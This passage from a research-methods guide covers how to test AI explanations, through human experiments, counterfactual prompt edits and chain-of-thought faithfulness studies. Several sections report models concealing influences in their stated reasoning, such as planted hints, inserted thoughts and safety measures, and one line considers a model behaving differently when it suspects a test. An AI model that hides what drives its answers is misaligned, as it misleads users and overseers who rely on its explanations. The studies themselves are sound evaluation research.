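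Few experiments include all six, so it matters which are missing. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 1,277 people whether a person or an AI had written short social media posts. Estimated accuracy was 50.2% for people who saw only the posts, 51.2% for those who also saw hints from an ordinary language model, and 63.8% for those who saw hints from a model trained to improve human decisions.

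This is good evidence that the trained hints beat both no hints and ordinary ones. But no group saw the AI's answer alone. A language model standing in for the participant on an earlier set of posts was right 76.4% of the time, so people might have done better if the AI had simply told them its answer.

Comparing an explanation only with no explanation can also overstate its benefit. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Most of the benefit apparently did not depend on which words were highlighted.

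Comparing an explanation with a deliberately false one can show whether readers respond to its truth. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI's help. Some of the AI's suggestions came with ordinary reasons, some with deliberately false ones, and some with only a statement that the AI had thought carefully. When people rated the responses one at a time, their trust did not differ significantly by type (p = .60). When they ranked responses side by side, they trusted the false reasons less than the ordinary ones. Most users see one explanation at a time, so the separate ratings are the better guide to practice. Researchers who use false explanations should tell participants afterwards.

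### Matching the texts and preventing leaks

A real explanation may beat a placebic one just because it is longer or sounds more certain. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that began "I am not sure" made people less confident than those that sounded certain. A placebic explanation should therefore have about as many words as the real one, the same number of bullet points and equally confident wording.

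Researchers can use a template to keep the layout the same. Shu and colleagues wrote all their hints as two to six bullet points starting "Look for". Researchers can also keep each screen open for the same minimum time and record how long people spend on it. If the group with real explanations took longer, the extra thinking may have helped them. This effect is not always large. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), which compared AI explanations with retrieved passages, found almost no overall correlation between time and accuracy (r = .099).

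An explanation leaks the answer when readers can work out the AI's answer from the explanation's wording without following its reasoning. Shu and colleagues instructed their models not to give a verdict, but a hint could still suggest one. In hints about the same AI-written post, "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests a machine, while "informal emotive language" suggests a person. Another language model classified 81.4% of the trained hints for AI-written posts as pointing towards AI, compared with less than 40% for every other set of hints. The trained hints may therefore have worked partly by revealing the model's verdict.

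One way to check whether the explanations reveal the AI's answer is to show people the explanations without the cases and ask them to guess the answer. If they usually guess correctly, the fair comparison is with a group that sees the AI's answer but no explanation.

### An experiment with shuffled explanations

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from consumption in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the SHAP scores for 60 weeks into short explanations in plain language. The same language models then played the readers, instructed to act like someone who knew little about machine learning. They made 2,730 judgments across five tasks.

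| Task | Judgments | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 720 | .417 | .392 |
| The same, with shuffled explanations as a control | 600 | .450 | .479 |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 360 | .533 | .579 |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 330 | .364 | .405 |
| Say whether a forecast is reliable: normal inputs | 360 | .950 | .983 |
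| Say whether a forecast is reliable: unfamiliar inputs | 360 | .300 | .150 |

Readers without explanations still saw the SHAP scores, so these comparisons mostly test what the prose added to the facts. None of the differences in the first four tasks was statistically significant.

In the second task, some readers saw a shuffled explanation, which came from a different week. Accuracy was .450 with no explanation, .479 with the real one and .458 with the shuffled one. Average confidence on a 5-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that seeing text raised confidence, whatever the text said.

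The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. Real explanations raised confidence significantly (p = .0015), while the effect of shuffled ones was borderline (p = .051). The difference between the two was not significant (p = .12), but that does not show that they had the same effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no significant effect of explanations on confidence in an experiment with people (p = .65).

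The accuracy results do not establish equivalence either. The researchers set a margin of about 5 percentage points and required a 95% probability that the true difference between real and shuffled explanations lay inside it. The probability was 43.1%. The task was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit. Readers had to choose between four sizes of error, and 29 of the 60 errors were "medium", so a reader who always answered "medium" would have scored .483, higher than any of the three groups did.

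Shuffling has limits as a control. A shuffled explanation could still be useful if it included the model's typical error, which was the same every week. It could also mention another week's forecast, which an attentive reader might notice. The researchers shuffled only once, and a different shuffle would have given slightly different results.

The clearest effect came from the task with unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replaced the previous weeks' consumption with extreme values, very low in cold seasons and very high in warm ones, then ran the model again and generated new explanations. Readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations described the SHAP scores for the altered inputs but did not lead readers to notice that the inputs made no sense.

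This task had no shuffled control, so we can't tell whether the content of the explanations or just the presence of text made the results worse. The explanations may also have given away an answer, because the researchers had asked the models to say how much confidence a forecast deserved. One published example, for a normal week, includes the sentence "You can reasonably trust the prediction" and suggests a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours, although the forecast was off by 33. The readers were language models, which can be poor substitutes for people, so the result is a reason to repeat the test with human readers.

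### How many people to recruit

Sample size depends on the smallest difference that matters. Researchers often express it as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d, an experiment needs about

16 / d² people per group

The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7, where 1.96 is the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 16 / 0.25 = 64 people per group, about the size of the groups in Shymanski and colleagues' retirement experiment. For d = 0.2, it gives 16 / 0.04 = 400. The formula assumes two groups of equal size with similar variation and one independent result from each person.

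Showing that two groups are equivalent takes a different calculation. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the margin is 0.5 points. The number per group is

2 × 1.2² × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.5² ≈ 99

This figure assumes the same 80% chance of success, a 5% level for each of the two one-sided tests, and a true difference of exactly zero. If the true difference were 0.1, the experiment would need about 117 people per group. If the true difference were zero but the margin were halved to 0.25, it would need about 395 per group.

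For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. If the lender's officers are right 70% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.46. A gain of 5 percentage points then gives a d of about 0.11, and detecting it takes roughly 1,340 independent decisions per group. By the same formula, detecting the gap between .450 and .479 in Lukassen and colleagues' second task would take about 4,800 judgments per group. They collected 120 judgments without explanations and 240 with real ones, although comparing the same weeks across conditions makes each judgment somewhat more informative.

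### Repeated answers, pay and preregistration

Asking each person for many answers is cheaper, but answers from one person tend to resemble each other. If each person gives k answers and the correlation between them is r, the experiment needs 1 + (k − 1) × r times as many answers as it would with one answer per person. If each loan officer makes 20 decisions and the correlation is .05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × .05 = 1.95. The lender then needs about 2,620 decisions per group instead of 1,340, which takes 131 officers.

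The analysis also has to account for repeated answers from the same person and about the same post. Shu and colleagues collected 14,789 answers from their 1,277 participants. Their statistical model included each person's skill, each post's difficulty and people's improvement with practice. Treating all the answers as independent would have made the estimates look more precise than they were.

Participants who are paid the same whatever they answer have little reason to read an explanation carefully. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by online workers and found that only 47 described both a base payment and a bonus. Hullman and colleagues say that the rule for paying participants should match the rule for scoring them. If the lender considers a bad loan five times as costly as a lost customer, participants whose bonus treats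 the two mistakes equally will learn the wrong trade-off.

Paying people for accuracy can cause a different problem, because they may copy the AI without reading its explanation. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out that the usual bonus rewards a correct final answer whether people worked it out or copied it. If the AI is usually right, copying is a sensible way to earn the bonus. That is acceptable if people could also copy the AI in the real job. If the aim is to find out what they learned from the explanation, the bonus should depend on questions they answer afterwards without the AI.

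Preregistration means publishing the study plan before collecting data. The plan should state the claim, the main outcome, the margin, the number of participants, the analysis and the rules for excluding data. Without preregistration, researchers can choose whichever outcome looks best, as they could have in the retirement experiment, where the two measures of performance disagreed.

The rule for handling unusable answers can also change a study's result. In Lukassen and colleagues' first task, 95 of the 720 replies had no readable confidence rating, and all 95 counted as wrong. Including them, accuracy was .417 without explanations and .392 with explanations. Excluding them, the figures are .467 and .465, so the apparent harm almost disappears.

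## Checking a stated reason by changing the input

An explanation that names a cause implies a prediction, which is that the output would change if the cause did. Anyone who can run the model can check that prediction without recruiting a single reader. The check on the invented lender takes one calculation, because the formula always gives the same score for the same applicant. Language models need more care, since they can answer the same prompt differently each time. The procedure has five steps:

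1. Rewrite the explanation as a prediction, such as "if X changed, the model would do Y less often".
2. Write a second version of the input that changes X and nothing else.
3. Run both versions many times, in fresh conversations so that the model can't see its earlier answers.
4. Compare how often Y happens with each version.
5. Edit something that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and see whether the rate stays about the same.

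People tend to skip the last step, but it matters because some models are so unstable that almost any edit changes the answer. For those models, a changed answer after editing X is weak evidence that the answer depended on X.

### Why a language model misread a function

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, an automated pipeline that looks for odd behaviour in language models and investigates it by editing prompts. One prompt contained a 50-line animation script for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain. The script included a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 (0 + 2) to 11 (9 + 2). In 26 of 30 runs, Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9.

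The names "max" and "min" may have misled the model. When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b" and left the rest of the script alone, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. It also tried other edits. The last column below applies CHIVE's rule, which labels an edit causal if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points and not causal if it changes it by at most 15.

| Edit | Runs with the error (originally 87%) | Label under the rule |
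|---|---|---|
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% | Causal |
| Rename them to multiplier and offset | 10% | Causal |
| Rename only max | 17% | Causal |
| Rename only min | 7% | Causal |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% | None |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | None |
| Add a comment saying what each one does | 73% | Not causal |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | Not causal |

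Changing either name removed most of Gemma's errors, so the combination of the two apparently caused them. The names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits, preserved much of the error. The rest of the script made no difference, and even a comment spelling out the arithmetic barely helped.

CHIVE also produces a written explanation of each behaviour. The explanation for this one lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma noticed the bug but avoided mentioning it in order to be helpful. Asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the error rate, but that doesn't refute the idea. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as their answer key.

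### How the pipeline works and what it costs

CHIVE first runs the target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. An investigating model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It then writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, such as whether a response puts the top of the range near max.

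Next, the investigator tests roughly 10 to 15 edits, with 30 new responses to each, and another model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response. Fixing the question in advance matters because an investigator who could reword it later could make almost any edit look successful. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers drop investigations that score below 8 out of 10.

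An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models, and roughly half of that goes to the edits. This excludes the cost of running the target model. A version with fewer edits and 10 responses to each costs about $0.90.

The researchers took up to four edits from each investigation and made them into claims that a predictor could judge true or false. Each claim stated that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 points. The model that described the edits did not see their results, so that its descriptions would not give away the answer. The researchers then removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits whose effects they could not reproduce and edits that changed more than one thing. This cut the Gemma set from 4,433 claims to 1,294, but the main findings were the same with and without these filters.

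### How much change to expect from chance

Two batches of runs will usually give different rates even if the edit does nothing. If the true rate is 50% and each batch has 30 runs, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points. The binomial distribution gives the chance that an edit with no effect will nevertheless appear to have one:

| Runs of each version | Chance of a shift above 15 points | Chance of a shift of 50 points or more |
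|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4% |
| 30 | 25% | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 100 | 3% | Practically zero |

Someone who tries 15 useless edits with 30 runs each should therefore expect three or four of them to move the rate by more than 15 points. This is why CHIVE leaves a gap between its two thresholds. A useless edit may fall between them and get no label, but it will almost never count as causal.

Edits with moderate effects are harder to classify. If an edit's true effect is to lower the rate from 65% to 35%, CHIVE will label it causal about 7% of the time and not causal about 11% of the time. Testing for effects of that size requires more runs.

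The thresholds also do not define what a cause is. An effect of 20 points may matter a great deal when the behaviour is rejecting job applicants. With enough runs, a tester can choose a smaller margin and use an equivalence test to show that an edit does not matter.

### Can tools that read activations predict the effects of edits?

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of them, and a sparse autoencoder splits them into features with short labels. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also query one of the tools up to five times.

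Each score below is the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score .5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | .814 | .810 | .808 | .812 |
| GPT-5.5 | .819 | .810 | .812 | .809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .793 | .784 | .654 | .746 |

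None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The results were similar for a second target model and with different numbers of queries.

The tools changed the predictors' answers but did not improve them overall. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel of a streamer called "xqc" although the user had not named anyone. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

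Such mistakes were common because the tools usually described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that the edited part caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 claims where the edit had worked.

Similar tools had helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as something absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, whereas the causes CHIVE finds are already in the prompt, where a predictor can read them without any tool.

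This is a fair test of whether the tools help explain ordinary behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues point out several limits. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones. The predictors could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment itself. Anyone who can run the edits doesn't need to predict their effects, so the tools matter most when the edits can't be run. In those cases, the researchers now treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

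### Can models learn to predict or explain their own behaviour?

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on the results of edits. After a conversation, each model had to say whether a particular edit would have changed its response. Both models improved on new investigations, including ones whose prompts came from a different source. They also became better at judging whether a hint in the prompt had influenced them, although the training had not targeted hints.

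In one of the hint tests, a user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of the cases where it had not. The larger model made the opposite error, and even after training it recognised the opinion's influence in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

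Training the models to write explanations worked less well. When the researchers asked the models to explain an answer, the larger model's accuracy in attributing it to the hint rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

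The models also showed no sign of using private knowledge of themselves. After training on the same data about Qwen3-8B, a Llama model predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen itself did. A model that correctly predicts the effect of an edit may therefore have learned only what models like it tend to do.

### Planted hints

Before CHIVE, most tests of this kind planted a cause in the prompt instead of looking for one. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They added features that pushed a language model towards a particular answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and found that these changed the model's answers without appearing in its written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time,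 and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning had openly relied on the hint. The share of influential hints acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relationship to model size.

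DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier score. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. A second method of scoring the same responses shows that the choice of judge greatly affects the result. This method counted any response containing certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

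| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the prompt lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

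For the professor hint, the two methods' acknowledgement rates differ by 43 points. A response such as "the professor believes it is B, but let me work it out" mentions the hint without acknowledging reliance on it. Anyone reporting an acknowledgement rate should therefore state what counted as acknowledgement and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions. Young compared the two automated methods with each other but not with human labels.

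The result also depends on whether the judge reads the model's reasoning or its final answer, which is all that many users see. Young used a rougher keyword count and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young ran each version of a question only once, so some of the switches may have been due to chance. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter design. It includes only questions that the model first answered correctly, adds hints that point to wrong answers, and leaves the questions open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Repeated runs would still be useful, because a model that answers a question correctly once may not do so every time.

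Researchers have also inserted reasons into models' reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), one inserted thought was to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Such insertions changed the models' answers, but the models did not disclose this influence.

#### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a model's reasoning can omit a hint and still be accurate about what it includes. When they repeated the usual test on three small models, at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then replaced the failed reasoning with three dots. In one setting, this changed the answer in 60% of cases, so in those cases the reasoning had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint.

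They also took reasoning written in response to a hinted question and attached it to the same question without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely, so the hint had worked partly through the reasoning. When they sampled 16 responses to each question instead of one, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to almost 90% for one model. Extra samples made little difference for the two subtler hints.

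The judge they used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable. It detected only 31% of them, and only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real. They repeated the test with three dots using only responses that contained none of the hint's wording, and their conclusion held.

The objection is sound if the question is whether the stated reasoning affected the answer at all. But a reader normally sees one explanation, not 16. If it leaves out the professor, the reader can't tell that removing the professor would change the answer. It may be fairer to call the explanation incomplete than unfaithful, but it still fails as a guide to what the model would do if the input changed.

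A larger problem is that planted hints test only the causes researchers thought to plant. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that another model could use to predict their answers to altered questions. This improved detection of planted hints by 35 points, but prediction accuracy on more general changes by only 2 points. The improvement did not even carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for it.

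CHIVE can find similar failures without planting anything. A user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs. Its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When Karvonen and colleagues moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

### Inserted words and edited concepts

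Another early approach, in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023), searched for small additions that changed a model's answer. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their judgments. One model read about a man in a black suit and judged that this neither proved nor ruled out "a tall person in a suit". When the researchers changed the second phrase to "a tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the added word, "blue".

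Across three sets of questions, the worst-performing models failed in this way on 37%, 52% and 59% of the examples. The researchers were searching for words that would cause a failure, so these figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general. An explanation could also be right to leave out an inserted word if that word drew the model's attention to another part of the sentence. Conversely, an explanation could pass by repeating every word of the input.

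Atanasova and colleagues also tested explanations by giving a model only the reasons it had stated. One model had explained a judgment by writing that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model decided that the second followed from the first.

Explanations tend to refer to broad facts, such as a person's age or experience, so single words are often too small a unit to edit. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edited whole concepts instead. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality but never mentioned gender.

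The swap raised the older candidate's share from 26% to 70%. This 44-point increase is about seven times the standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. CHIVE's rule would still give the edit no label, because the increase is below the rule's 50-point threshold.

Matton and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score. For each concept in a question, they measure how far editing the concept shifts the distribution of the model's answers and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so it is high when explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects. A model that always cited skills and never gender would score badly if gender had the larger effect.

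A language model writes the edits, and a statistical model pools results from similar questions so that each question needs fewer runs. In tests of this method, some explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of safety measures on the answers. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

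A tester can also ask the model what change to the input would change its output. If the model rates a patient's risk of heart disease as high, its answer might be that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would have made the rating low. The tester then enters the same patient details with 110 in a new conversation and checks whether the rating changes to low.

The edit should also be about as small as possible. If any pressure below 110 would change the answer, a suggestion of 80 is true but gives little information about the model's threshold. Mayne and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to meet both requirements. When not asked for the smallest edit, the models usually suggested edits that worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit, they often suggested one too small to change the answer.

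The same problem arises in arithmetic. One model correctly solved a word problem in which a box weighs 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 more pounds and then doubles, ending at 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, which gives (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22. The correct starting weight was 3.5 pounds.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, applied this kind of check to suggested edits, lists of important words, and "redactions", in which a model removes the words it supposedly needed for its answer. The results varied by explanation type, model and task, so a good result for one model's suggested edits is weak evidence about its lists of important words.

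*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds a measure of whether the suggested edits fall on the parts of a text that people had marked as evidence. This helps find edits that change an answer in odd ways. But like any score based on reasons people marked as right, it is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

### Deletion and randomisation checks for feature attributions

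A feature attribution can list dozens of scores, so testers usually check the ranking as a whole. They delete the highest-scoring features and measure how much the model's performance falls, or keep only those features and measure how much performance remains. If deleting the highest-scoring features makes no more difference than deleting random ones, the ranking is probably wrong.

A tester who deletes an input must still give the model some value in its place, and the result depends on that value. The refused applicant had an income of 38, a debt of 20 and an age of 40, and the lender's formula gave a score of 28. Replacing the age with zero lowers the score by 8, to 20, which makes age look nearly as important as debt, since replacing the debt with zero raises the score by 10. But no applicant is zero years old, and replacing the age with the average, 45, moves the score by only 1 point.

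One remedy, called ROAR, deletes the supposedly important features from the training data and retrains the model. Although the new model has been trained on inputs with these gaps, it may have learned to rely on different features from the original. The result shows which features hold useful information, but the original model may not have used them.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed testing saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight parts of a picture, by changing the model instead of the input. One check replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and draws the map again. A map that explains what the model learned should look quite different afterwards. In a formula such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the weights are the explanation, so changing them must change the explanation. Another check trains a new model on the same pictures with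 shuffled labels.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, did well on other tests but produced maps that did not depend on the model's parameters or training data. Such maps may mostly trace the outlines in a picture, which can look convincing whatever the model has learned.

However, a method that fails this check isn't necessarily faulty. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of randomising a model depend on the task. If each picture contains one object on a plain background, a method may fail because the trained and random models both produce maps that highlight the object. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures were built with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing is also limited evidence, because a map can change when the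 model does and still highlight the wrong things.

### When edits mislead

A tester may change more than intended. In the nursing example, one of GPT-3.5's explanations suggested that a 54-year-old probably had more work experience. Lowering the age would therefore also lower the experience a reader assumes, and the tester couldn't tell which had mattered. Stating the same number of years of experience in both versions would help. Pictures are harder to edit cleanly. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits the objects that a model's explanation cites, so it checks that each edit stays local and makes sense before using the result.

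Editing an input can also create a case that would never occur. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records produced medically inconsistent patients. A model's response to such a patient may be poor evidence of how it treats real ones. The paper instead compares real records that differ in one or two features, and scores explanations by how much they improve predictions. This keeps the cases realistic, but when two features differ, the comparison cannot show which one changed the answer.

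Sometimes either of two causes is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has a debt above 15 or has missed a payment, and an applicant has done both. Removing either the debt or the missed payment alone doesn't change the decision, because the other is still enough for a refusal. A tester who made one edit at a time would conclude that neither mattered, and would wrongly reject a letter that named both.

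The remedy is to edit the suspected causes together as well as separately, but the number of runs grows quickly. Ten possible causes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination 30 times would take 30,720 runs. In practice, testers have to choose the combinations most relevant to the explanation.

Some reasons are not in the prompt. A model might refrain from harming someone because its activations represent the situation as probably a test. To check this, a tester would need a version of the scenario that the model took to be real. A comment published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* says it would be hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. Making the scenario more realistic would also change many other details, any of which could affect the model's behaviour.

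## Scoring an explanation by how much it improves prediction

A counterfactual check tests one stated reason at a time, while a simulatability test scores the whole explanation by how well it helps a predictor guess the model's other answers. The predictor, which may be a person or another model, sees an input and the model's answer, then guesses how the model will answer a related input. It guesses first without the explanation and then with it. A guess is correct if it matches the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

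### Why accuracy needs a baseline

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) ran an early version of this test on self-explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it is not.

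For each explanation, language models wrote ten related yes-or-no questions. Human annotators judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. About four in ten questions were excluded because the explanation implied no answer. On the rest, the models' actual answers matched the implied ones about 80% of the time.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only with explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to the 80%. The two models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were equally hard, a predictor who knew all the right answers could have scored about 76% without the explanations.

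They did check that their measure can detect a bad explanation. When they made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, the match between implied and actual answers fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. So a badly wrong explanation scores worse than an ordinary one, but an ordinary one could still add nothing to what the reader already knew.

The study gives another reason to distrust ratings. People's judgments of how plausible an explanation was barely correlated with how well it predicted the model's answers (r = .012). Different raters' judgments correlated with each other at .388, so disagreement among them doesn't account for this. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not improve how well those explanations predict its answers.

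### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues subtract the baseline and then divide by the room left for improvement. They call the result normalised simulatability gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from .70 to .80, the score is .10 / .30 = .33, which means the explanation removed a third of the predictor's errors. A score of 1 means it removed all of them, and 0 means it made no overall difference.

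A negative score means the explanation made predictions worse. If accuracy falls from .70 to .64, the score is −.06 / .30 = −.20, so the predictor made a fifth more errors. Scores can go far below −1. For example, a fall from .90 to .50 gives −.40 / .10 = −4.

The score becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 1. Suppose a predictor gets 98 of 100 guesses right without explanations. Getting one more right with explanations gives a score of .50, and getting one fewer right gives −.50. With a baseline of .70, one guess would change the score by only about .03. If the baseline is exactly 1, the score is undefined.

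A trivial benefit can also produce a respectable score, because a rise in accuracy from .97 to .98 gives .33 as well. Anyone who reports the score should therefore report both accuracies and the number of guesses.

### What self-explanations added for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families on 7,000 pairs of related questions. Six of the seven datasets described people, and the task was to predict something about each person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh contained road dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged the results across them. Four of the five, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the 18 models being explained.

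Self-explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. The table shows some of these models. Its last column gives the share of pairs on which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
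| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The smallest models wrote the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. The subject mattered more than model size, with an average gain of 42.8% on diabetes and only 6.0% on the road dilemmas. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

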